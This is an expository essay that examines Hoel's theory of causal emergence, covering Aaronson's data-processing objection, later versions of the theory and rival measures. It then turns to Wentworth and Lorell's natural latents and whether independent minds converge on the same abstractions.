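We can also match the distributions in the other direction by giving the eighth microstate a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/14, which makes A and B equally likely. The uncertainty about the next microstate is then 2.40 bits. Knowing the present microstate leaves log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, of uncertainty half the time and none the other half, an average of 1.40 bits. The difference is 1 bit, so the microscale now scores as highly as the macroscale.

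These ties are not a coincidence of the example. Aaronson points to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Let X and Y be the present and next microstates, and let A and B now stand for the present and next macrostates, whatever the grouping. Since X determines A and Y determines B,

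I(X; Y) = I(A; Y) + I(X; Y | A) ≥ I(A; Y),

I(A; Y) = I(A; B) + I(A; Y | B) ≥ I(A; B).

The term I(X; Y | A) is the information the present microstate gives about the next microstate beyond what the present macrostate gives. I(A; Y | B) is the information the present macrostate gives about the next microstate beyond what the next macrostate gives. Neither term can be negative, so I(X; Y) ≥ I(A; B), and no grouping can have more mutual information than the microscale when both use the same distribution.

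A matching distribution always exists because Hoel sets a macrostate by setting its microstates with equal weights, so every experiment on macrostates is also an experiment on microstates. The table gives the scores, in bits, for three systems under both distributions.

| System | Microstates equally likely: full detail | Microstates equally likely: grouped | Macrostates equally likely: full detail | Macrostates equally likely: grouped |
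|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, three scrambled | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eight states, seven scrambled evenly | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eight states, seven scrambled unevenly | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

Hoel uses the example in the last row to show that grouped microstates need not behave identically. The first seven states still lead only to one another, but each has its own pattern of probabilities. Hoel compares the 0.81 in the first column of scores with the 1.00 in the last, so the macroscale scores higher. But when both descriptions are scored under the same distribution, the full description scores higher with either one, because the exact microstate gives some information about which scrambled state comes next.

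### Hoel's replies

Hoel wrote a five-page response to Aaronson, who read it and stood by his objection. Hoel defends the theory with several separate arguments.

One argument concerns observed frequencies. *When the map is better than the territory* argues that how often someone uses a light switch has no bearing on how strongly the switch controls the bulb. A measure of causation should therefore ignore those frequencies and weight the possible interventions equally, much as a randomized trial assigns treatments by chance. This is a good reason not to rely on observed frequencies, but Aaronson's objection doesn't rely on them either. Equal weights on microstates and equal weights on macrostates are both independent of what the system usually does, so the light switch example gives no reason to use the first when scoring the microscale and the second when scoring the macroscale.

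Equal weighting also depends on a choice about how finely to divide the states. Suppose physicists discover that the eighth state is really seven states that scramble among themselves. The system now has 14 microstates in two groups of seven. With equal weights, the microscale scores log₂ 14 − log₂ 7 = 1 bit, the same as the macroscale, so the causal emergence disappears even though A and B behave as before. As with Jaynes's two kinds of argon, the figure depends on which distinctions the physicists include.

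Hoel also objects to making macrostates inherit their weights from microstates, because we would then have to count the atomic arrangements that amount to "up" and "down" to find out how strongly a switch controls a bulb. That would be an odd requirement, but we can also match the two scales by starting with equal weights for "up" and "down", which requires no counting to score the macroscale. Hoel replies that this treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale, and that a critic must therefore either give up comparing scales or accept causal emergence.

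A third possibility is to compare the scales using two records of one experiment, which avoids treating one scale as if it were the other. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin and sets the eight-state system to state 8 on tails, or to one of the other seven states at random on heads. One assistant records only the macrostates before and after, and another records the exact microstates. Both records show 1 bit of influence. The second assistant can reconstruct the first one's record, but the first can't reconstruct the second's.

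A further reply in the paper's discussion section is that nature may itself intervene on a system with regular frequencies, some of which may be uniform over macrostates. This could happen. For example, something in a cell's surroundings might put a molecular switch in each of its two positions equally often, however many atomic arrangements each position has. Equal weights on the macrostates would then describe something real. But the microscale would receive the same input and score at least as highly. Aaronson adds that unknown interventions could produce many other distributions. The reply also fits badly with the light switch argument that natural frequencies should not affect a measure of causation.

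Comolatti and Hoel (2022) acknowledge in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* that average effective information shows no emergence under the observed distribution, but they argue that other measures of causation do. Hoel has also conceded that nobody has proved that effective information is the uniquely correct measure.

### Where the noise comes from

The theory has a problem in physics even if we accept separate uniform distributions for the two scales. In an isolated classical system, each microstate has exactly one successor, and no two microstates have the same successor, so N states give the maximum effective information, log₂ N. A coarse-graining into M groups, with M less than N, can have at most log₂ M. The microscale therefore always has more effective information, and according to the theory, temperature would never emerge in a perfectly isolated gas.

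Hoel responds that whether fundamental physics has this property is an open question, and that real systems are exposed to outside noise anyway. Many physicists reply that noise is whatever a model leaves out. On that view, which scale has more causal power depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system, and the macroscale no longer has more if the boundary includes enough of the surroundings. Albantakis answers that a description of the whole universe as one unit would not identify any of the things in it, and that identifying them requires a measure of causation. This reasonably explains why we might want such a measure, but it means that the noise depends partly on a choice of what to model.

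Symmetry can rule out causal emergence as well. If the rows of a transition matrix contain the same probabilities in different orders, and so do its columns, then weighting the microstates equally already achieves the channel's capacity. The system of two independent bits, which flip with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, has this property. Its full description has 0.81 bits of effective information, and no coarser grouping of its states has more than 0.65. Of the five groupings that satisfy closure, effective information is therefore highest for the one that keeps every microstate separate.

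### Ambiguous interventions and the order of operations

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise problems that would remain even if Hoel could answer Aaronson. They argue that Hoel's theory recommends high-level variables, such as total cholesterol, on which interventions are ambiguous, and that its predictions can depend on the order of the calculation. They trace both problems to averaging and to a maximum entropy distribution (here, equal weights) that is "extraneous to the system under investigation".

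One of their examples, which *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) reprints, has three states:

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full description scores 0.66 bits. The best grouping puts states 1 and 2 together and scores 0.68, so the theory prefers it. (If the macrostates are equally likely at both scales, the full description scores 0.74.)

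An experimenter who follows this advice and sets the system to {1, 2} will find that it moves to state 3 with probability 0.1 if they used state 1, or 0.2 if they used state 2. Hoel's rule gives the average, 0.15. An experimenter who always uses the same microstate won't observe that probability, and one whose equipment usually produces state 2 will observe something closer to 0.2.

A drug trial averages over patients who respond differently, and the result can still be a proper causal effect. As one of the referees of Eberhardt and Lee's paper explains, this case is worse because a cause's influence on its effect should not depend on how someone set the cause. Here it does, since learning that the experimenter used state 2 raises the chance of reaching state 3 from 15 percent to 20 percent.

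Another referee suggested that combining causes with opposite effects should lower the score, so the theory would tend to avoid ambiguous groupings. That is true when the effects conflict strongly, but in the three-state system, the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the score by less than ignoring which of the first two states comes next raises it. Maximizing effective information can therefore select an ambiguous grouping when other gains outweigh the ambiguity.

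Eberhardt and Lee consider two operations that we can apply when looking two time steps ahead. Abstraction groups the states, and marginalization leaves out the intermediate time step. The order in which we apply them can change the answer, even though both only remove detail.

Suppose we group first. The system stays in {1, 2} for one step with probability 0.85, so the macroscopic model gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 for two steps. Now suppose we follow the microstates for two steps and group afterwards. A system that starts in state 1 is in {1, 2} two steps later with probability

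0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.75.

From state 2 the corresponding probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.70. The average is 0.725, not 0.7225.

The discrepancy is small here, but its cause is general. The macroscopic model treats states 1 and 2 as equally likely at every step. After one step from an equal mix, the system is in state 1 with probability 0.45 and in state 2 with probability 0.40. It is also more likely to stay in the group from state 1, so the model slightly underestimates the chance of staying a second time. A starting mix of about 52 percent state 1 and 48 percent state 2 would keep the same proportions for as long as the system stayed in the group, and the two calculations would agree. The transition matrix determines that mix, whereas the equal weights come from the theory.

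Closed coarse-grainings avoid both problems. In the eight-state system with seven evenly scrambled states, every microstate in A always stays in A, so it doesn't matter which one the experimenter sets or when the grouping takes place. The same is true of the unevenly scrambled version, as long as the outcome of interest is the next macrostate. The theory's most persuasive examples are therefore ones in which closure alone supports the grouping. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* concludes that the theory needs further constraints on how to group states, beyond maximizing effective information.

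### What the score depends on

A referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper partly defends Hoel, suggesting that it is legitimate to use a different uniform distribution at each scale when studying a mechanism in itself rather than the activity of a system that contains it. An engineer might reasonably ask how reliably a device responds to each of its two settings, regardless of how many atomic arrangements realise each one. Researchers still use this convention. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), for example, gives macrostates equal weights and divides each one's weight evenly among its microstates.

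The engineer's question has a definite answer, but that answer is a fact about the device under a particular distribution of interventions. A different question would weight the interventions differently, and its answer would be equally factual. Measurements of causal power at two scales can't be compared directly if each uses a different distribution, because they have no common baseline.

Even after matching, the macrostate is the more efficient description. When A and B are equally likely in the eight-state system, specifying the macrostate takes 1 bit and specifying the microstate takes 2.40 bits, but each provides 1 bit of information about the future. Shalizi and Moore found a similar advantage for the internal energy of argon. This efficiency is a good reason to use the macrostate, but the microstate has no less influence. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, likewise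 interprets Hoel's result as being about explanation and knowledge, not new causal powers.

The most efficient coarse-graining can also differ from the one with the most total influence. In the two-bit system, the full description has the highest effective information, but the first bit alone has the highest effectiveness, 0.53 against 0.40 for the full description. Researchers often use effectiveness to compare descriptions of different sizes, since larger systems can have more effective information simply because they have more states. The transition matrix doesn't determine which measure to maximize.

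A high macroscopic score also doesn't answer Kim's exclusion argument. If the eight-state system is in state 3, that microstate guarantees that the next macrostate will be A. This is true whatever weights the other states are given, and the exclusion argument requires only this kind of sufficiency from the microscale. Aaronson sees no conflict to resolve, since reductionists have always accepted both that a nose consists of particles that obey physical laws and that its owner scratches it because it itches. Yablo's pigeon example offers a better defence of high-level causes, because the argument that red is a better cause than scarlet depends on what the pigeon would have done with other shades and doesn't require red to carry more information than scarlet. Hoel has since proposed a second version of the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025).

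## Do later versions of causal emergence escape the objection?

Aaronson's objection concerns effective information, the score in the 2013 theory. Hoel now concedes in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". He has defended the idea itself, first by looking for causal emergence with other measures of causation and then by replacing the score.

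### Other measures of causation

Philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have proposed many measures of how strongly a cause c produces an effect e. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* compares about a dozen of them, from covariance to measures by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Most combine sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency, s, is the probability that e follows c. Necessity is 1 − q, where q is the probability that e follows when something other than c happens.

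To calculate q, someone has to decide which alternatives to c to include and how much weight to give each. The paper's example is a plant that dies because a friend forgot to water it. The friend could have saved it, but so could the Queen of England. If both possibilities get equal weight, the Queen is as much to blame as the friend.

Comolatti and Hoel therefore tried three intervention distributions. The observed distribution weights each state by how often the system visits it in the long run. The maximum entropy distribution weights all states equally. The local distribution includes only states close to the actual one, such as those that differ from it by a single bit. They prefer the local distribution but admit in *Consilience in Causation* (2025), the published version of the study, that it leaves open how close a state must be to count as local.

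The main test system has 16 microstates in two groups of eight, ON and OFF, and it jumps to the other group at every step. The macroscale therefore alternates perfectly between ON and OFF, however noisy the jumps between individual microstates are. Every measure showed causal emergence for at least some transitions and some amounts of noise. Causal emergence was absent in only one condition, when effective information was averaged under the observed distribution, which makes it ordinary mutual information.

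The noisiest version of this system shows why the measures disagree. Each state leads to the eight states on the other side with equal probability. All 16 states are equally common in the long run, so the observed and maximum entropy distributions are the same. From a microstate to one on the other side, s is 1/8 and q is 7/120. From ON to OFF, s is 1 and q is 0.

| Measure | Formula | Microstate to microstate | ON to OFF |
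|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | s − q | 0.07 | 1 |
| Lewis | (s − q) / s | 0.53 | 1 |
| Cheng | (s − q) / (1 − q) | 0.07 | 1 |
| Average effective information | I(C; E) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Much of the rise in the first row comes from changing the effect from one exact microscopic state to a macroscopic state that covers any of eight. If we ask how strongly one exact ON state makes the system go OFF, s is 1 and q is 7/15, so Eells's measure is already 0.53. The rest comes from necessity, because any of seven other ON states would also have turned the system OFF.

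That second part is Yablo's point about the pigeon. Unlike mutual information, these measures detect whether a description of the cause includes needless detail. But a cause can fit its effect better without having more influence on it.

Comolatti and Hoel answer that mutual information is not usually considered a measure of causation, so its failure to show emergence doesn't matter. They accept that choosing a measure and an intervention distribution involves some subjectivity, but deny that causal emergence comes from it.

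### Causal emergence 2.0

The second version of the theory makes sufficiency and necessity its foundation. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the published form of *Causal Emergence 2.0*, scores each scale by adding its average sufficiency and necessity and subtracting 1. He also gives a version based on information theory:

score = determinism + specificity − 1,

where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy. This is the first version's effectiveness. Hoel no longer multiplies it by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, because that factor changes with the scale.

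The method then has four steps:

1. Discard any coarse-graining that misdescribes the microscopic dynamics. The test places a random walker on each microstate, follows it for five time steps and compares the result with the macroscopic prediction. Any discrepancy disqualifies the grouping.
2. Find the remaining grouping with the highest score. If several tie, take the most detailed. This is the endpoint.
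3. Find the longest path from the microstates to the endpoint, in which each grouping merges groups from the one before.
4. Credit each grouping on the path with the amount by which it raises the score.

The walkers' first step already tests for closure, so only closed coarse-grainings pass. This deals with the ambiguous interventions that Eberhardt and Lee objected to in *Causal Emergence*.

In one of Hoel's examples, an eight-state system scores 0.66 in full detail. The score rises to 1 as four states with identical transition probabilities merge, and further merging doesn't raise it. Hoel also defines emergent complexity, which measures how evenly the gains are spread along a path. It is zero if one step produces the whole gain, and log₂ L if L steps contribute equally. Two otherwise similar systems have 1.67 and 2.56 bits because intermediate scales contribute more in the second.

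This changes the theory's answer to Kim's exclusion argument. In the first version, the macroscale with the highest score displaced the microscale. In the second, the microscale keeps its own contribution and higher scales add to it.

Hoel still recommends equal weights at every scale, but says the new theory can detect emergence without them. His evidence is a system with two blocks of four states. From any state, the system is equally likely to jump to any of the four states in the same block. He weights the microstates by their long-run frequencies and gives each block the total weight of its members. Both scales then describe the same experiment, which is the comparison Aaronson's objection requires. Effective information shows no emergence, but the new score still rises.

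### Where the gain comes from

Hoel's papers don't break this gain down, but his definitions are enough to do so. Let C be the present state and E the next one. Written out, determinism plus specificity minus 1 is

[1 − H(E | C) / log₂ n] + H(E) / log₂ n − 1 = I(C; E) / log₂ n.

The score is therefore mutual information divided by the most information that n states could carry. In the block system, with all eight states equally likely, the present state determines only which block the next state will be in. That is 1 bit, and dividing it by log₂ 8 = 3 gives a score of 1/3. The two blocks also carry 1 bit, but log₂ 2 is 1, so their score is 1. The gain of 2/3 comes entirely from the smaller divisor.

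Weighting the blocks differently doesn't change this. The system never leaves the block it starts in, so its long-run frequencies depend on where it starts. If it starts in the first block with probability 0.9, both scales carry 0.47 bits, but the microscale scores 0.16 and the macroscale 0.47. The macroscale scores three times as high under any such weighting, unless the system is certain to start in one particular block, in which case both score zero. Hoel is right that the result doesn't require equal weights, but the gain still comes from counting states.

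With matched distributions, grouping never increases mutual information, but the new score rises whenever grouping reduces mutual information by a smaller percentage than it reduces log₂ n. A coarse-graining can therefore lose information about the future and still count as causally emergent.

Hoel's own variation on the block system includes such cases. He gradually shifts probability from jumping within a block to staying in the same state, until every state leads only to itself. The table shows the start, midpoint and end of this change, with all microstates equally likely.

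| Chance of staying put | Information, full detail | Information, two blocks | Score, full detail | Score, two blocks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.625 | 1.45 bits | 1 bit | 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 3.00 bits | 1 bit | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

Halfway through, grouping discards almost a third of the information, and by the theory's measure the gain is 0.52. At the end, the microstates carry three times as much information as the blocks, and the two scales score the same. Hoel considers the decline in emergence sensible, because the microstates become easier to tell apart by their effects.

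The critique *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives a four-state example in which the old and new scores differ. In it, no faults lead to no faults, and one or two faults lead to two. Grouping the states by their number of faults raises the old score, effective information, from 0.811 to 0.918 bits, but the gain vanishes once the detailed states get the weights that the grouped experiment implies. The new score still rises with those weights, from 0.46 to 0.58, because its divisor falls from log₂ 4 to log₂ 3.

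### Four copies of each state

We can also produce this kind of emergence by changing a description. Suppose a system has two states, each of which always leads to itself. Its score is 1, and grouping its states can't raise it. If we split each state into four copies that behave identically, and the system moves at random among the four at every step, the result is exactly Hoel's block system, with a score of 1/3. Merging the copies brings the score back to 1, so by the theory's measure the causal emergence is 2/3.

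With k copies of each state, the score in full detail is 1/(1 + log₂ k), so 512 copies would lower it to 1/10 and raise the reported emergence to 0.9. The version based on sufficiency and necessity has no logarithm but has the same problem. Its score is 1/(2k − 1), or 1/7 for four copies, and merging the copies restores it to 1.

Hoel's text contains a good reply. If the four copies are physically different states, the choice among them is real noise. No microstate is sufficient for the exact microstate that follows, and none is necessary for it, since three others could have led to it. Merging the copies removes both kinds of uncertainty. Hoel's example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of its particles was not, because many other arrangements would have produced it. On this view, dividing by log₂ n is a correction,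 since a scale shouldn't count as a stronger cause merely for having more states.

This is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of how closely causes and effects correspond. It supports the claim that temperature is a better answer than a list of particle positions when someone asks why the thermostat reads 20°C, but not Hoel's further claim that macroscales "contribute additional causal power". In the block system, someone who knows the microstate can predict the next block perfectly, just as someone who knows only the block can.

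The reply also requires a settled list of microstates. Comolatti and Hoel say the theory is relative to whatever scale a researcher starts from, which need not be a fundamental one. Two physicists could therefore agree on every prediction about the blocks and still report different amounts of emergence, because one counts a single state where the other counts four. Dividing a state more finely creates emergence in this case, although it removed the emergence in the first version's eight-state example.

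Hoel rejects some rival theories because they use mutual information. He points out that in a cycle of gates that copy their inputs, mutual information depends on how varied the starting states are, even though the gates work equally well in every case. But under the observed distribution, his own determinism-based score is mutual information divided by a constant. If his objection defeats the rival theories, it also defeats the robustness test on the block system.

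Hoel allows researchers to restore the factor log₂ n if they want a single scale that combines a high score with plenty of detail. In the original block system, the two scales then tie at 1 bit again. So whether the blocks are emergent depends on whether the researcher wants the total information or the share of the maximum.

### From one path to every partition

A single path can't represent systems whose coarse-grainings branch, as the closed groupings of the two-bit system do. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) score every partition instead of only those on one path. They then compare each partition with every finer partition whose groups can be merged to form it, and credit it only with its gain over the highest-scoring of these. The partitions with positive gains form what they call the emergent hierarchy.

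One of Jansma and Hoel's examples has five states: one that the system can leave but never enter, two that form a cycle and two in which it ends up. Of the 52 partitions, only four besides the full description make a positive contribution. The partition with the largest gain is the one a person would probably choose, with one group for each of the three roles. Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which only one of 877 partitions contributes. They build these from cycles, which become simpler only when all their states are merged.

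The gains called "contributions" don't generally add up to 1, the highest possible score, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Jansma and Hoel suggest that future work might divide the total properly, perhaps with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

They also drop the consistency check, reporting without data that it made no significant difference to their results. It can make a difference in other systems, such as Eberhardt and Lee's three-state example. Merging states 1 and 2 there raises the new score from 0.42 to 0.68, so the method assigns this grouping a gain of 0.26. Hoel's earlier check would have discarded the grouping because the chance of moving to state 3 is 0.1 from state 1 and 0.2 from state 2. Without the check, the theory again selects variables on which interventions are ambiguous.

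Jansma and Hoel keep equal weights at each scale. They object that weights carried up from the microscale would turn the macroscopic analysis into mere observation. This seems wrong when an experimenter sets the microstates, because setting a microstate also sets the macrostate that contains it.

In the two-bit system, the extended method gives the first bit a gain of 0.12. It gives about 0.003 each to two groupings that keep the first bit but record the second only when the first has one particular value, although neither grouping is closed. The second bit gets no gain, because it flips more often and scores only 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the full description. Yet the second bit is closed, like the first, so someone who wants to predict it needs to track nothing else. The method narrows the choice, but it does so by favouring the more reliable variable.

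### Rival measures of emergence

Jiang Zhang and colleagues measure how nearly reversible a system's dynamics are, using the singular values of its transition matrix. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix preserves differences along a particular direction, so values near zero correspond to distinctions that the dynamics erase. *Causal Emergence 2.0* describes the method as averaging the singular values above a cut-off and subtracting the average of all of them. This avoids searching through every partition, but the researcher has to choose the cut-off.

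The cut-off below which singular values are ignored can determine the result. Suppose that at each step Hoel's block system stays in its current state with probability 0.02 and otherwise follows its original transition probabilities. Two of its singular values are then 1 and the other six are 0.02. Emergence is 0.735 with a cut-off of 0.05, which excludes the six small values, but zero with a cut-off of 0.01, which includes all eight.

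Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues use information decomposition, which separates the information a system's parts provide individually from the information they provide only together, called synergy. McKenzie notes that defining emergence through synergy doesn't depend on a method of coarse-graining. It does depend on how someone divides the system into parts. Suppose two bits change at random, except that they stay equal if they start equal and stay unequal if they start unequal. If all four states are equally likely, neither bit alone provides any information about the next state, but together they provide 1 bit, all of it synergy. If we instead describe the same system by its first bit and whether the two bits match, the second variable provides the whole bit by itself, so there is no synergy.

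*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* applies a similar decomposition to interventions and treats coarse-graining as a way of absorbing synergy into a macroscopic variable. In the example, the variable "do the bits match" absorbs the synergy. The method still needs the division into parts, and it also requires choosing an intervention distribution.

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth look for dynamical independence, a condition close to informational closure. It doesn't favor a variable simply for having fewer states. The researcher must choose which kinds of macroscopic variable to consider and how many dimensions they may have. Real data rarely meet the condition exactly, so the researcher must also set a tolerance.

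Other researchers have kept effective information but restricted which groupings qualify. Liu and Zhang describe later work that also requires macrostates to predict microstates to a prescribed accuracy. This excludes groupings that score highly but describe the system poorly, though the required accuracy is another choice that someone has to justify.

*A Law of Emergence* (2025) instead calculates effective information at each length scale, using maximum entropy interventions, and argues that it peaks at an intermediate scale in systems with local interactions. It calls this peak the natural scale of emergence, because the system responds most to control there. The peak does not show that an experimenter could carry out those interventions or would want to apply them equally often. The paper describes the measure as "experimenter-centric" and says the peak marks where causal structure is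 most accessible to an external observer.

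## Would independent minds settle on the same abstractions?

Even if no score singles out the right coarse-graining, different observers might still arrive at the same one. AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they often will. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some fairly small summaries of the world capture the information relevant for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. If the hypothesis is right, people could state goals for an AI system in concepts the system already has.

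The main argument for the hypothesis is that most details of distant things have no predictable effect on us. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to track where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not each of the cat's hairs, because noise hides their effects before they reach the mouse. A dog chasing the cat and a person trying to photograph it need the same information as the mouse, although their goals differ.

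Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also point to language. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be far too few if the word could mean any possible grouping of things. They must therefore have narrowed down the candidate meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that humans converge on the same abstractions, but it tells us less about other kinds of minds, because all babies have human brains.

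### Natural latents

Two people can agree on every prediction and still have different concepts, because theories with different internal structures can predict the same observations. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. Wentworth and Lorell ask what else is needed for the concepts to match. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Latent variables are quantities that are not directly observed, such as the bias of a coin, but that a model uses to explain observations.

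Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature of the gas can be measured from either of two large chunks that are not too close together, which satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, measuring the molecules in one chunk gives almost no further information about those in the other, because chaotic motion has scrambled everything else. This satisfies mediation, so temperature is a natural latent to a very good approximation.

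Their main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable. One person can compute R from X₁ alone, another from X₂ alone, and they always get the same answer. Because Λ is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so the two people's answers are independent too. Answers that are independent and always equal can't vary, so each value of Λ allows only one value of R.

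A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other. They can differ only in how they label their values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents are both mediators. If Alice's is natural, the theorem also guarantees a translation, meaning that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this guarantee holds only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

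Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell also give error bounds. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, which is whichever face came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent for anyone who knows it. The median is nearly redundant, because someone who saw only the second batch would lack, on average, 0.058 bits of information about the median of the first. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within twice that amount, or about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which either face could come up more often.

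The bias is only an approximate natural latent, since 1,000 flips determine it only to within about three percentage points. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either batch. But a rounded bias no longer explains all of the correlation between the batches, so Carol can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

### Many systems have no natural latent

The two parts can also be a system's present and next states. In the four-state system that never leaves state 4, whether the system is in state 4 is then an exact natural latent. The present and next states each reveal it, and if the system is in one of the other three states, its next state is independent of its present one. If all four states are equally likely, this variable contains 0.81 bits, which is all the information that the present and next states share.

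The present and next states of the two-bit system, whose bits flip with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, also share about 0.81 bits of information, but the system has no exact natural latent. Any state can follow any other, so only a constant is certain to have the same value in both states, and a constant can't explain the correlation between them.

We can see how far it falls short from the first bit alone. The bit's present value is a perfect mediator, but someone who sees only the next value is still missing 0.47 bits of information about it. A constant is perfectly redundant but leaves 0.53 bits of correlation between the two values unexplained. Each error is about half of the one bit the variable can hold. If the bit flipped only once in a thousand steps, its present value would be almost redundant, with an error of about 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell likewise expect natural latents where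 one feature of a system stays fixed long enough for everything else to be scrambled.

Natural latents are therefore much rarer than closed coarse-grainings, of which the two-bit system has five. If no natural latent exists, Alice has no guarantee that any of her mediators will translate.

### Who divides the data?

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same parts. Suppose the data consist of four readings: two copies of a fair bit S, and two noise bits, N₁ and N₂, independent of S and of each other. The natural latent depends on how someone divides these readings into parts.

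| X₁ | X₂ | Natural latent | Information in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of S, and N₁ | The other copy of S, and N₂ | S | 1 bit |
| Both copies of S | Both noise bits | A constant | 0 bits |

In the top row's division, either part reveals S and the noise bits are independent of each other, so S meets both conditions. In the bottom row's division, the parts are independent, so there is no correlation to explain and only a constant can be read off both. If Alice used the top division and Bob the bottom one, they could agree on the probability of every reading, but only Alice would find a concept.

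Which variable is the natural latent can also depend on the observer's instruments. Suppose three bits, S, N₁ and N₂, are equally real features of a system. If two instruments both register S, and one also registers N₁ while the other registers N₂, then S is the natural latent. If both instead register N₁, and one also registers S while the other registers N₂, then the natural latent is N₁.

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's research, and this dependence on the choice of variables was one of their main objections. Wentworth replied that physics determines how to divide a system into variables. He argued that because influences travel locally, each variable should describe a patch of space and time, and it makes little sense to mix the states of distant patches into one variable. How someone describes the inside of a patch doesn't matter,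 he said, because the patch contains the same information either way. The critics' side answered that physicists do use variables that mix distant places, such as when they describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it.

Locality is a good way to choose the parts of a gas. Someone can divide the container left from right or top from bottom, into chunks of many sizes, and temperature will be a natural latent each time, as long as each chunk contains enough molecules to have a steady temperature. It is less clear that regions of space are the relevant parts of a text or an economy.

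Some widely shared concepts don't fit the conditions even when the parts are obvious. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on a floor, you can't tell from any one of them that there are three objects. Yet any mind capable of arithmetic would presumably have the concept of three. A commenter on an online introduction to the theory, also called *Natural Latents*, worries that the theory's method is circular because it starts with concepts we already have, such as dogs, and works backwards. The commenter prefers the approach of thermodynamics, which started with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at macrostates.

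### What the theorems leave open

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that Wentworth's results relied on infinite limits. One of these results, the telephone theorem, concerns information passing through a series of stages. Each stage can lose information but can't add any, so after enough stages only what passes on almost intact remains. Nobody knew how well this held over a realistic number of stages. The 2025 theorems largely answer the objection, since they apply to finite data and include error bounds.

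Another of their objections, which still stands, is that the theorems concern how much information a variable contains, not how hard it is to extract. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored his data only in a form scrambled by such a function, Alice's latent would still be a function of what he stored, but nobody could in practice compute it. Wentworth agreed that his results did not deal with this problem. So the translation theorem shows that Bob has enough information to form Alice's concept, but not that he has the concept.

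Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect independent minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. A mind that can pass only a little information between its parts would benefit from keeping the smallest mediator. A mind that must not rely too heavily on any single observation would benefit from tracking whatever is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell present this as intuition and have not proved it.

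The assumption of shared predictions is also a problem. The theorems still hold with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth acknowledges that they can fail with small disagreements about the observations. A variant that measures information by the length of computer programs avoids this problem. Without a fix of this kind, the theorems would not apply to humans and AI systems, whose predictions never match exactly.

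Jaynes's story of two kinds of argon shows what the assumption allows. Today's chemists and later chemists who have Whifnium agree about every experiment that doesn't involve it. If temperature is a natural latent over those shared observations, it will carry over into the later chemists' theory, even though they assign a different entropy to the mixing of argon. Wentworth and Lorell suggest scientists could use this result to check which of their concepts will survive a change of theory. But the distinction between the two kinds of argon explains observations that only the later chemists can make, so the theorem gives no reason to expect today's chemists to share it.

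### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also gives conditions under which agents will share concepts, but it doesn't require a single division of the data. Abram Demski explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a fixed list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. Condensation minimizes how much text the clerk has to fetch for each combination of questions, whereas ordinary compression would minimize the total length of the notebooks, even if that scrambled everything together.

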